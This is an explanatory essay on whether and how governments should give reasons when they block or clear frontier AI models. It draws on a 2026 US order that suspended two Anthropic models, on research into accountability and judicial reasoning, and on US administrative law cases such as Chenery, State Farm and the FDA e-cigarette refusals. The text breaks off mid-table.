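# The Reasons Governments Give for Blocking or Clearing AI Models

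## What a release decision is and what it means to give reasons for it

A release decision is any act by which a government blocks, withdraws, delays, conditions or permits access to an AI model. Many legal systems require public bodies to explain their decisions, an obligation lawyers call the duty to give reasons. In June 2026, an order from the United States Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. It then became a practical question whether the duty covers release decisions, and how much a government should explain where it does not.

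A company that is told it may not offer its model will want to know why. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic reported that the directive came in a letter without specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials feared a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. But officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to infer which report had prompted the order.

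Both were frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that were as capable, or nearly as capable, as any that existed at the time. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the term a "moving relative benchmark", and a model can drop out of the class simply because better ones appear. Regulators need a more definite test. President Trump told agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross that threshold, and developers can ask about their own models but cannot look the threshold up.

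The other basic terms come from administrative law. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, or APA, is the general statute governing how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an agency as any authority of the federal government outside a list of exceptions that begins with Congress and the courts. The Commerce Department is an agency under this definition. The record is the material that was before the decision-maker at the time of the decision, including test results, intelligence reports, the developer's own submissions and any evidence against the decision. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the judges would have released the model themselves. Review is not always available, because the APA's chapter on judicial review,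 as GovInfo publishes it, excludes cases where another statute precludes review or where the law commits the action to the agency's discretion.

### Notice, evidence, findings and reasons

People who argue about whether a government has "explained" a decision often mean different things by the word. If an imaginary agency stopped a developer from offering a model called Heron, some would say the agency had explained its decision by announcing it, while others would say so only if it had shown its evidence.

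| What the developer might receive | Example for Heron |
|---|---|
| Notice | "From 1 March you may not offer Heron to the public." |
| Evidence | A log of tests in which Heron wrote working attacks on 14 of 40 unpatched flaws in hospital software |
| Finding of fact | "Even with its safeguards on, Heron can attack hospital software in ways that no other available model can." |
| Reasons | "The statute lets us stop a model that adds a serious risk to critical infrastructure. Heron adds one, because hospitals need three months to patch these flaws and no other available model can exploit them." |

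Mistakes can enter at any step. An accurate log can still lead to a wrong finding, for instance if the testers gave Heron source code that no real attacker would have, or if nobody ran the same test on its competitors. The agency can also give poor reasons for a correct finding, for instance if the statute requires a risk to national security and the agency never connects hospitals to national security. A developer that has only the notice can't check for any of these mistakes. A developer that has the log but no findings can dispute the test, but it doesn't know whether the test decided the matter. Anthropic was in roughly this position. It reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and replied that other public models could find them too. Without written findings, it could not tell whether this reply addressed the government's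 concern.

*Giving Reasons for Decisions*, a textbook chapter on administrative law, begins by separating the duty to give reasons from the duty to give notice. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the Office of the Federal Register, requires decisions that follow a formal hearing to include a statement of "findings and conclusions, and the reasons or basis" for them, on every material issue of fact, law or discretion in the record. That rule does not cover a letter that an agency sends without a hearing, but its wording is a useful template for a full explanation. In *Germany v Commission* (1963, available on lagen.nu), Advocate General Roemer similarly recalled that a decision had to indicate the essential findings of fact and the legal considerations that determined it, so that the parties and the Court could test whether it was well founded.

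A citation of legal authority identifies the power an agency is using but does not explain why the facts call for its use, so it is not in itself a reason. For example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited export-control laws and threatened penalties but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The letter gave Anthropic notice and a legal citation, but not a statement of reasons, which is a document that links the legal standard, the facts found and the decision.

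### The forms a release decision takes

The simplest way to block a model is a ban, which stops a company from offering it at all. A withdrawal removes a model that people already use, so it also disrupts whatever they have built on it. In a licence refusal, an agency turns down a company's application for permission it needs. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency that denies a written application must give prompt notice. It must also briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory.

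An order's practical effect can differ from its legal form. The June order was a licence requirement that covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, so the practical result was a withdrawal. An explanation that covered only the legal form of such an order would address the danger of foreign access but could leave out why Americans should lose the model too.

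Staged or conditional access lies between blocking and clearing. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named entities and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anyone left off such a list will want to know why others are on it. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites sources who said the administration had since begun choosing which companies get early access to new models, a choice the developers used to make.

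Some release decisions take the form of an informal request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) covers the clearest case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", and on 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. A company may in principle decline a request, but Conner argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and that the export-control order worked as an implicit threat. This is an inference about motive, though the timing makes it reasonable. The White House told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for releases, and on that view there is no decision to explain.

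Clearance can lift a restriction or end a review without objection. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, he referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a technology reaches users or uses that the government did not authorise. In that sentence, Lutnick names the kind of risk but does not say whether the models had changed, the safeguards had improved or officials had reconsidered.

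Government silence is the hardest form of release decision to interpret, because an outsider cannot tell whether officials found no problem or never finished the review. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order contains no rule for what happens if the 30 days pass without a government response. Presumably the company may go ahead, since the order also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

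American law has terms for most of these forms. The APA defines "licensing" to include granting, denying, suspending, withdrawing, limiting or conditioning a licence, and a licence can be any "form of permission". Silence is covered too, because "agency action" includes a failure to act. The informal request fits least well because it neither grants nor denies anything. The order itself creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to enforce the 30-day arrangement.

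### Who the reasons are for

*The Foundations of the Duty to Give Reasons and a Normative Reconstruction*, by the law professor Joana Mendes, describes what reasons do in European Union law. They let the people concerned defend their rights, let courts check legality, and let member states and "all interested nationals" see how the institutions are using their powers. For release decisions, it helps to divide the readers into four groups: the developer, the courts, the legislature and public, and other developers.

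The developer needs enough detail to contest the decision or fix the problem. For a jailbreak, the developer needs to know which technique officials saw, what the model produced and what change would satisfy them. A judge needs less technical detail and doesn't have to be able to repeat the test, but has to be able to follow the agency's reasoning from the record to the legal standard.

Legislators want to know whether the executive has stayed within the powers they gave it. Six days after the order, two members of Congress from each party sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked for the order's legal authority and factual basis, the technical evaluations and the names of the bodies that took part in them, and the department's criteria for lifting the requirement. They also asked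 whether other models with the same capability, including ones that anyone can download, remained unrestricted. They offered to hear some of the answers in a classified meeting. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that the order had not gone through review by other agencies and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026).

The public's needs are more basic. People want to know that a decision exists, what sort of danger prompted it and who is responsible for it. In June, Anthropic, rather than the administration, disclosed the decision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to this but accepted that governments must withhold or delay some announcements of this kind.

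Other developers want to know the rule behind a decision so they can tell whether their own model is next. The four members of Congress asked on their behalf what "principled distinctions, if any" the department was drawing among models. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach that month as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, and reported that this had caused major uncertainty in the industry. An agency does not reduce that uncertainty by giving its reasons privately to one company. The review framework that followed from the executive order has the same problem. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the large companies had read it but open-source developers largely had not. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not establish,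 among other things, which models it covers.

These needs conflict. The technical detail that lets a developer repair its safeguards may be unsafe to publish, and a public summary may not give a court enough detail.

### Why frontier models are a hard case

Uncertainty alone does not remove the duty to give reasons for a decision. Mendes's examples come from bank supervision, where the European Central Bank can withdraw a bank's licence and regulators act on predictions about "threats" and "financial stability", terms whose meaning is worked out case by case. European law still requires them to give reasons. Frontier models add difficulties that bank supervisors face in milder form or not at all.

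The evidence for a release decision goes out of date quickly. "No other model can do this" may be true on the day of the decision and false a few weeks later, when a competitor releases its next version. A finding about a jailbreak no longer holds once the developer blocks the technique. The Commerce Department's position changed just as quickly. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), less than three weeks passed between the first directive and its removal, with a partial relaxation in between. By the time a court case or congressional inquiry ends, the facts it concerns may well have changed.

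Explaining a decision can also help attackers. A precise account of a jailbreak is almost a set of instructions, and a list of software flaws found by a model helps anyone who wants to exploit them before they are patched. The pressure for secrecy is therefore strongest where the weakness is most serious, but it varies considerably from case to case. Anthropic published a one-sentence description of the technique behind the June order. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it.

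Conner counts three American companies with a clear lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a handful of others behind them. With so few firms, an agency cannot hide a developer's identity by removing its name from a published decision, and any commercial secret in the reasons would reach the developer's closest rivals. There are also few decisions, so developers have little precedent from which to work out a rule. Favouritism is harder to rule out too. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through, and without stated reasons an outsider would struggle to distinguish that from a real difference in risk.

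Officials can do harm by wrongly blocking a model as well as by wrongly clearing one. Mythos reportedly found ways to break into widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Wrongly clearing such a model may give criminals and hostile states the same ability, while wrongly blocking it takes that ability away from the people who repair software. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) found frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors within days. Chatham House noted that the users shut out by the directive included cyber defenders in partner countries. An agency therefore cannot justify blocking a model simply as the cautious choice, because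 the delay may leave software open to attack.

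## What giving reasons does for accuracy, legitimacy and review

An agency can do harm by blocking a model or by clearing one, so it matters whether having to explain a decision helps officials get it right. Defenders of the duty to give reasons say it does. They also say that explanation makes official power more legitimate and lets courts check an agency's work and hold the agency to the same standard next time. Researchers have tested parts of each claim, but mostly on judges, students and members of the public, and hardly at all on officials who regulate technology.

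### Accuracy

The argument that giving reasons improves accuracy starts from a familiar experience, in which a conclusion seems sound until its author tries to write down the steps that lead to it. Judges say such a conclusion "won't write". *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) quotes Patricia Wald, an American appeals judge, who said that it was not so unusual to change the result halfway through writing an opinion for this reason.

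In the imaginary case of Heron, an agency blocked the model because it could attack hospital software. An official who writes "no other available model can exploit these flaws" has to ask how she knows. If nobody ran the test on other models, she can order one before the decision goes out. An official who finds the gap a week after the announcement has a strong motive to hide it. But writing reasons can't expose a fault that the evidence doesn't show. If the testers gave Heron unrealistic help and this isn't in the log, the official may write a coherent statement based on a bad test.

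Expecting a reader may matter as much as writing the reasons down. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before people form a judgement, they have to learn that they will answer for it. They must not know what their audience wants to hear, and they should believe that it is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their view. They then look for objections in advance. Tetlock was blunter in an interview with Government Executive (2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

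Outside those conditions, people take shortcuts. Someone who knows the audience's opinion can adopt it, and someone who has already taken a position tends to defend it. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), which applies this research to intelligence agencies, lists defensiveness and further investment in failing projects among the effects. Accountability can also worsen bias when one choice is easier to justify than the other. Blocking a model may well be easier to justify, because an attack that follows a clearance has identifiable victims, while nobody can name the hospital that a blocked model would have protected. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar defence in intelligence work, where an analyst who overestimated an enemy can claim to have made the right mistake, since underestimating the enemy would have been far worse. An agency could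 counter this tendency by requiring officials to write down the downsides of blocking as well as the risk of clearing.

Serving judges have taken part in more direct tests. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018) examined whether Chinese judges who write their reasons before deciding are less swayed by dislike of a defendant. Liu's 2016 dissertation gives the design and figures for the main experiment. In September 2016, 145 judges on training courses in Zhejiang province read about a woman whom three men had robbed of a bag holding 80,360 yuan. She chased them in her car and hit their motorcycle, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Some also read that she was a government official and that the money was a bribe, facts that had no bearing on the charge.

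Liu randomly assigned the judges to decide at once, write reasons first, or wait one minute before deciding, then compared the average sentences each group gave.

| How the judge decided | Bribe not mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| After writing reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| After a one-minute pause | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

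Writing reasons and pausing each cut the gap by about three quarters, so Liu infers that writing helps mainly because it makes people stop and think. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 64.4% against 71.6% for those who decided at once. In a second case, a thief had a previous conviction, which Chinese law required the judges to count against him. The gap there stayed at roughly a year however the judges decided, so writing did not simply push every sentence towards the middle.

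These results are encouraging, but the groups were small. Only 51 judges decided immediately, and the reduction in the gap was significant only at the 10% level. There was no significant effect on the choice between acquittal and conviction. In the 2018 article, the bias also grew stronger when judges delegated the writing of reasons, much as some judges leave their opinions to law clerks. That should worry government departments, where a minister often makes the decision and the staff draft the letter. If Liu's result carries over, the person who decides should write the reasons, or at least read a draft before deciding.

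Larger experiments on the American public had more mixed results. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, asked 4,679 supporters of the two main parties about a highway bill. Support was 29.7 percentage points higher when respondents read that their own party, rather than the other party, backed the bill. Asking people to explain their view in a few sentences first barely changed this gap, while a simple cost-benefit calculation reduced it to 18.8 points. Giving reasons did more to correct the tendency to ignore the size of a benefit. It made people about 10 points more responsive to whether a crop insurance scheme created 500 jobs or 2,500, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

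Chen and Libgober suspect that partisans always had a vague but plausible reason available. An official who dislikes a company's politics has such a reason too, since almost any powerful model raises some national security concern. Requiring a fixed comparison would make vague reasons harder to use. For example, the agency might have to state how many of the 40 hospital flaws Heron exploited and how many each competing model exploited.

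Laboratory results may also overstate the benefits of accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most experiments leave participants unsure what the evaluator counts as a good procedure. Employees of a real organisation usually know, so they can follow the accepted procedure even when it is a poor one. In *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 simulation of an advertising meeting, professional agency staff who felt accountable sometimes favoured information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. An official who knows that the minister wants a model off the market is in much the same position.

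### Legitimacy

Some defenders of reason-giving would keep the duty even if it never improved a decision. The best known is the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw, whose *Reasoned Administration* (2007) starts by asking why officials explain themselves at all. Officials explain themselves to superiors, legislators and courts to avoid punishment, and to other agencies to get cooperation. Neither motive applies with much force to a private person or company under their authority. A practical answer is that legislators and courts want private parties to know the reasons, because people who can see an official's mistake will complain about it, which helps legislators and courts monitor officials.

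Mashaw thinks this answer leaves out something more basic. He borrows from the philosopher John Gardner the idea that rational beings need reasons for what they do, because without them their own lives make no sense to them. An authority that coerces someone without giving reasons ignores their capacity to reason and treats them, in Mashaw's words, as "a mere object of the law or political power". On this view, people have a right to reasons as citizens, whether or not the reasons help them win an appeal. Mashaw (2018) also argues in *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* that administration that gives reasons is truer to democratic values than lawmaking by courts or legislatures.

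The argument is an awkward fit for a technology company. A corporation has no life to make sense of, and most people would not feel that an unexplained order had insulted its dignity. The argument applies better to the people who run the company and those who use its models. The order of June 2026 singled out foreign nationals, and in Mashaw's terms a foreign researcher who lost access because of her nationality has a stronger claim to reasons than Anthropic.

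In *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, Staszewski (2009) ties legitimacy to explanations that concern the public interest and that free and equal citizens with different interests and outlooks could reasonably accept. If the agency blocked Heron because its owner had funded the opposition, and said so, the explanation would be true but would fail this test, because half the country could not reasonably accept it.

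Mashaw and Staszewski make claims about what governments owe people. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has run several experiments on whether people accept a decision more readily when they can see how officials reached it. In *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), she described to participants how health authorities set priorities among patients. Openness tended to weaken trust in health care. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), she found that openness helped less when a decision traded human life or health against other things.

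De Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam had more positive results in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), which used fictional decisions in schools. Openness could raise acceptance, but so could a careful justification from decision-makers who had met in private. An open process raised acceptance more than such a justification only when participants saw something close to an ideal deliberation.

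This last result is the most useful for release decisions because it separates explaining a decision from opening up the whole process. An agency that can't hold its meetings in public may still gain acceptance by explaining the outcome well. But the health care experiments give reason for caution, because a release decision also sets some people's safety against other people's benefit, and readers who see the trade-off may like the decision less. That would be a poor reason to hide the trade-off. On Mashaw's account, an agency that gives people its reasons has shown them the respect it owes, even if they reject those reasons. It hasn't shown that respect if people accept a decision only because they know nothing about it.

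### Consistency and review

Reasons also link one decision to the next. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If an agency withdraws Heron because Heron has some property, it implies that the property counts in favour of withdrawing any model that has it. The agency may find stronger reasons against withdrawal in a later case, but it can't treat the property as irrelevant without taking back its original reason.

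Suppose the agency says it withdrew Heron because someone found one narrow jailbreak. Another company's model, Osprey, then turns out to have a narrow jailbreak too. The agency can withdraw Osprey, admit its reason was wrong, or point to a difference between the two models. If it wants to keep Osprey available, it will probably look for a difference. Each difference it cites narrows its stated reason and adds another claim it has to prove.

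| Reason for withdrawing Heron | Other models the reason reaches | What the agency has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone found a narrow jailbreak | Every model with a narrow jailbreak, which may be every frontier model | That the jailbreak works |
| The jailbreak unlocks attacks on hospital software | Models with a jailbreak that has the same effect | What Heron produced when the testers used it |
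| It unlocks attacks that no other available model or tool makes possible | Models that add a comparable risk of their own | Results from the same test on competing models and tools |
| The developer also can't block it before attackers are likely to use it | Models with a weakness that is both serious and slow to fix | How long a repair would take |

The third row introduces marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. An agency that had to think about Osprey while writing about Heron would probably consider marginal risk before it sent anything out. The four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for roughly this kind of distinction in June.

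Schauer accepted that officials sometimes have good grounds for staying silent, because giving a reason commits them in later cases they can't all foresee. A reason that seems right for Heron may produce a bad result for a model that nobody has built yet. This is a real danger in a field where the facts change within weeks, but an agency can limit it by dating its reasons. For example, "No model available on 1 March could do this" commits the agency to a test but leaves it free to reach another answer in April.

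Officials can also avoid commitment by giving vague reasons. If an agency says "Heron raises national security concerns," its reason could cover a great many models, but no developer can tell whether its own model is covered, and no critic can prove that the agency has departed from the reason. Giving a reason therefore commits officials in the way Schauer describes only when the reason refers to properties that someone can check.

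Outside reviewers need such reasons because they can seldom judge a blocking decision by its results. If Heron never reaches the public, nobody will learn whether it would have shut down a hospital. Tetlock and Mellers describe the same difficulty with intelligence forecasts, where a sound warning looks mistaken once a government has acted on it and the threat has not appeared. A court can still check whether the agency's stated reasoning leads from the record to the decision. If it doesn't, an American court will often send the decision back to the agency (a remand).

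In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), a study of how federal agencies fared in the courts of appeals, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that in about 40% of the remanded cases they followed, the challengers eventually obtained major changes in the agency's position. So remands often make a difference, though critics have long suspected that agencies keep the decision and only rewrite the explanation. The figure doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better. A developer would also have to wait for a new decision, and winning after a year is worth little if its model is out of date by then.

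### Costs and bad reasons

The most obvious drawback of giving reasons is that it takes time. Liu's judges who wrote reasons in the self-defence case took an average of 322 seconds, compared with 206 for those who decided at once. A statement about a frontier model would take longer to draft than those two extra minutes, and the drafters need test results and legal advice before they start.

Many administrative lawyers fear a larger version of this problem. According to the "ossification" thesis, which Chen and Libgober trace to a 1992 article by Thomas McGarity, courts demand fuller explanations, so agencies build ever larger files to protect themselves, and rulemaking slows so much that they make fewer rules. Agencies might also turn to informal letters and requests that need less explanation. If that happened with AI models, a stricter duty to give reasons could leave developers with fewer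 reasons than they get now.

Jason and Susan Yackee tested the ossification thesis against records of federal rulemaking. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they found that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from acting, or from acting in reasonable time. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), which covered Interior Department regulations from 1950 to 1990, they found at most weak support for the thesis. Their data can't fully settle the matter, because a rule an agency never dared to begin leaves little trace. Both articles also concern general rules, which commonly take months or years. An order about one model may have to go out within days, so even a short delay could matter more. But the agency issuing it has to explain only one product and one set of tests, not a whole industry.

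Required explanations can also become boilerplate as officials learn which phrases get past a reviewer and reuse them. Tetlock and Mellers warn that systems for checking how analysts work can turn into bureaucratic ritual, where a show of rigour mainly deflects awkward questions. Analysts then try to impress their superiors instead of understanding the threat. Patil and colleagues add that people react badly to controls that treat them as incompetent, and that small changes of wording can matter. Someone told to "justify" a view may defend it, when a request to help others understand it would have led them to explain it.

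Reasons invented after the fact are harder to detect than boilerplate because they can be specific, well written and legally correct. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 32 American federal judges each work for 55 minutes on a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The sample was small, but the task was much closer to real judging than a short questionnaire. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges affirmed the judgment differed by 45% between the two defendants. Yet in their written reasons, the judges never mentioned the defendants' characteristics and concentrated on the precedent and on questions of law and policy.

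As Liu notes, these judges wrote their reasons only after reaching a verdict, so they could not change their minds while writing. That may explain why writing helped them so much less than it helped the judges in Zhejiang. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, later showed that Chinese judges under improper influence may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. An agency's skilled lawyers could presumably do the same for a minister who wanted to favour one AI company.

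Even a careful reader may therefore be unable to identify the real motive from a single statement. Schauer's argument helps somewhat, because an insincere reason commits an agency just as a sincere one does. If the agency withdrew Heron out of spite but cited its ability to attack hospital software, it will have trouble explaining why a friendlier company's model with the same ability stays on the market. The inconsistency will go unnoticed, however, unless someone compares the two decisions.

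### When only a judge or an inspector reads the reasons

A government may agree to write full reasons but show them only to a court or to an inspector, an independent official with access to secret files. This should still bring much of the gain in accuracy, because an official can find a gap in her own argument without any reader. In Liu's main experiment, a minute of silent thought did as much good as writing. Publicity may add little. In a separate experiment in the dissertation, Liu told some judges that law students would read and discuss their decisions anonymously, and these judges decided no differently from the rest. Liu cautions that this prospect may have been too weak to matter.

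An inspector who is well informed, interested in method and hard to predict might meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than the public does. That advantage disappears if the inspector approves everything, because officials then know in advance what will be accepted. A confidential reader also lacks the developer's knowledge. Anthropic could say at once that other public models could find the flaws in the demonstration it saw, but a judge who had only the file might never think to ask about other models.

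When an agency gives its reasons confidentially, its consistency depends on whom the government chooses to read them. A judge usually sees only the decision that a developer has challenged, and may not know that the agency cleared a similar model a month earlier. An inspector who reads every release decision can compare the two and hold the agency to its earlier reasons. Other developers still can't use those reasons to predict how the agency will treat their own models.

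Legitimacy suffers most when the reasons are confidential. The closed-door decisions that Swedish participants accepted came with a justification they could read. Under a confidential system, the public would know only that someone independent had checked the decision, which may reassure people who already trust the checker. The system would fail Staszewski's test, because citizens can't accept or reject an explanation they have never seen. It would also fail Mashaw's, because the developer and its users would have to obey an order without knowing why.

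## How United States courts test an agency's explanation

A duty to give reasons has little force unless someone can reject bad ones. In the United States, federal judges usually do this, applying a few short provisions of the APA and more than eighty years of case law. Congress has exempted some decisions from these rules, including most decisions under export-control law. The rules ordinarily apply to other federal agency decisions, and they would cover a new licensing scheme for AI models unless Congress provided otherwise.

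### What the APA requires

Section 555(e) of the APA usually requires an agency to state its grounds when it refuses a written application, but the statement can be very brief. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal banking official had refused permission for a new bank in a South Carolina town. The Supreme Court considered his explanation curt but adequate because it gave the deciding reason, which was that a new bank would not be profitable given the banks already there.

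A company that already holds a licence gets more protection. Under 5 U.S.C. § 558(c), an agency that wants to suspend or withdraw a licence must first give the company written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify this and a chance to comply. The agency can skip both steps if the company acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An agency that pulled a model over a serious jailbreak would almost certainly rely on the safety exception. A developer whose model never needed permission may have no licence for section 558(c) to protect.

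The U.S. Code's *Scope of review* provision, section 706, requires courts to set aside agency action that they find "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". It also lets them compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, so a developer could ask a judge to order a decision on an application that had been pending for a year.

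Judges use the "arbitrary and capricious" standard to test an agency's reasoning. The Supreme Court restated much of the test in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes that is also the closest precedent for a refusal to clear an AI model. The older cases behind it show what each part of the test requires.

### The reasons the agency gave at the time

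A court begins with the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and holds the agency to them. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a case about the reorganisation of a utility company. The company's managers had bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering the plan, and the Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company. It relied on what it took to be settled court rulings about the duties of managers, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers offered another ground, based on its experience with such reorganisations. The Court would not consider it because the Commission had not relied on it when making the decision. Congress had given that judgement to the Commission, so neither the lawyers nor the judges could make it instead.

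The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result on the grounds its lawyers had suggested. The Court upheld the new decision in 1947, so years of litigation had won the managers a better explanation but not a different outcome.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how strictly the Court can apply the rule. In 2017 the acting homeland security secretary ended a programme that shielded from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Nine months later, her successor wrote a memo with further reasons. The Court disregarded those reasons because the successor had chosen to defend the old decision instead of making a new one. It then found the original explanation inadequate. The acting secretary had not considered whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as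 work permits, or how far people had built their lives around the programme.

A similar limit applies to evidence. In the e-cigarette case, the companies cited a survey that came after their applications, and the Supreme Court refused to consider it because it was outside the record. If an agency refused to clear a developer's frontier model and a competitor released an equally capable one a week later, the developer could not use that release to show that the refusal had been unreasonable. It would have to ask the agency for a new decision.

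### The link between facts and decision

The court then examines whether the agency's reasons support its decision. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Four years later the highway safety agency dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all cars, mostly of a kind that people could easily detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The agency could have addressed its concern about detachable belts by requiring airbags, but it had not discussed that option.

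*State Farm* is still the standard account of what an explanation must contain. The agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency fails if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

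An agency that refuses an AI model could easily overlook an alternative, as the agency in the airbag case did. For example, it might have been able to license the model only for vetted security firms. The law does not require officials to discuss every alternative that critics can think of. But the Commerce Department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 in June 2026, so an agency could hardly claim that no one had thought of limited access.

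### A change of position

An agency may change its policy, but it has to show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy. It need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The Supreme Court applied this test in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could break its indecency rules, and the Court upheld the change. The Court expects a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

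The courts set a high bar for reliance. In one case about overtime pay at car dealerships, the industry had relied on the government's position for decades. A developer that planned a launch around six-month-old guidance might have spent a lot of money, but it would struggle to show reliance of that kind.

### The real reason

Before the 2020 census, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the form would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question since he took office and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the voting-rights explanation was contrived and sent the decision back.

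Ross had also overruled the Census Bureau's experts, who thought there was a better way to get the data. The Court accepted that part of his decision because he had considered the evidence and explained how he weighed it. By the same logic, an official could block a model that the government's own testers thought safe enough, if she explained her real reasons.

Few challengers win on this ground. Courts presume that officials acted properly, and they normally require a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they examine whether the stated reason was the real one. The census challengers had internal emails and sworn testimony from officials. A developer that suspected an agency of favouring its competitor would need evidence of similar quality, which most developers would never obtain.

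### The e-cigarette refusals

Under a 2009 statute, a company may not sell a new tobacco product until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it. The agency must refuse unless the company shows that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In deciding, it weighs the smokers who might quit against the people, many of them teenagers, who might start. In 2016 the FDA applied the statute to e-cigarettes, which were already on sale. More than 500 companies then sought permission for over 6.5 million products. Two of the companies, Triton and Vapetasia, made e-cigarette liquids with names like "Killer Kustard Blueberry".

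The case is fairly similar to that of frontier models. A technical agency had to apply a broad legal test to a new product that people already used, and that might help one group while harming another. The FDA had also told companies over several years what it would look for, and Triton and Vapetasia argued that it refused their products under a different standard. The Supreme Court ruled on four alleged changes to the standard.

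| Subject | What the FDA told companies beforehand | Why it refused, or what it did | The Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | It required no specific study, but other evidence had to be rigorous | The companies had no randomised trial, long-term cohort study or equally robust evidence | No change, because the guidance had promised so little |
| Comparisons | Companies should compare their product with others and justify their choice | They had not shown a benefit over tobacco-flavoured products | No change, because this followed naturally from the guidance |
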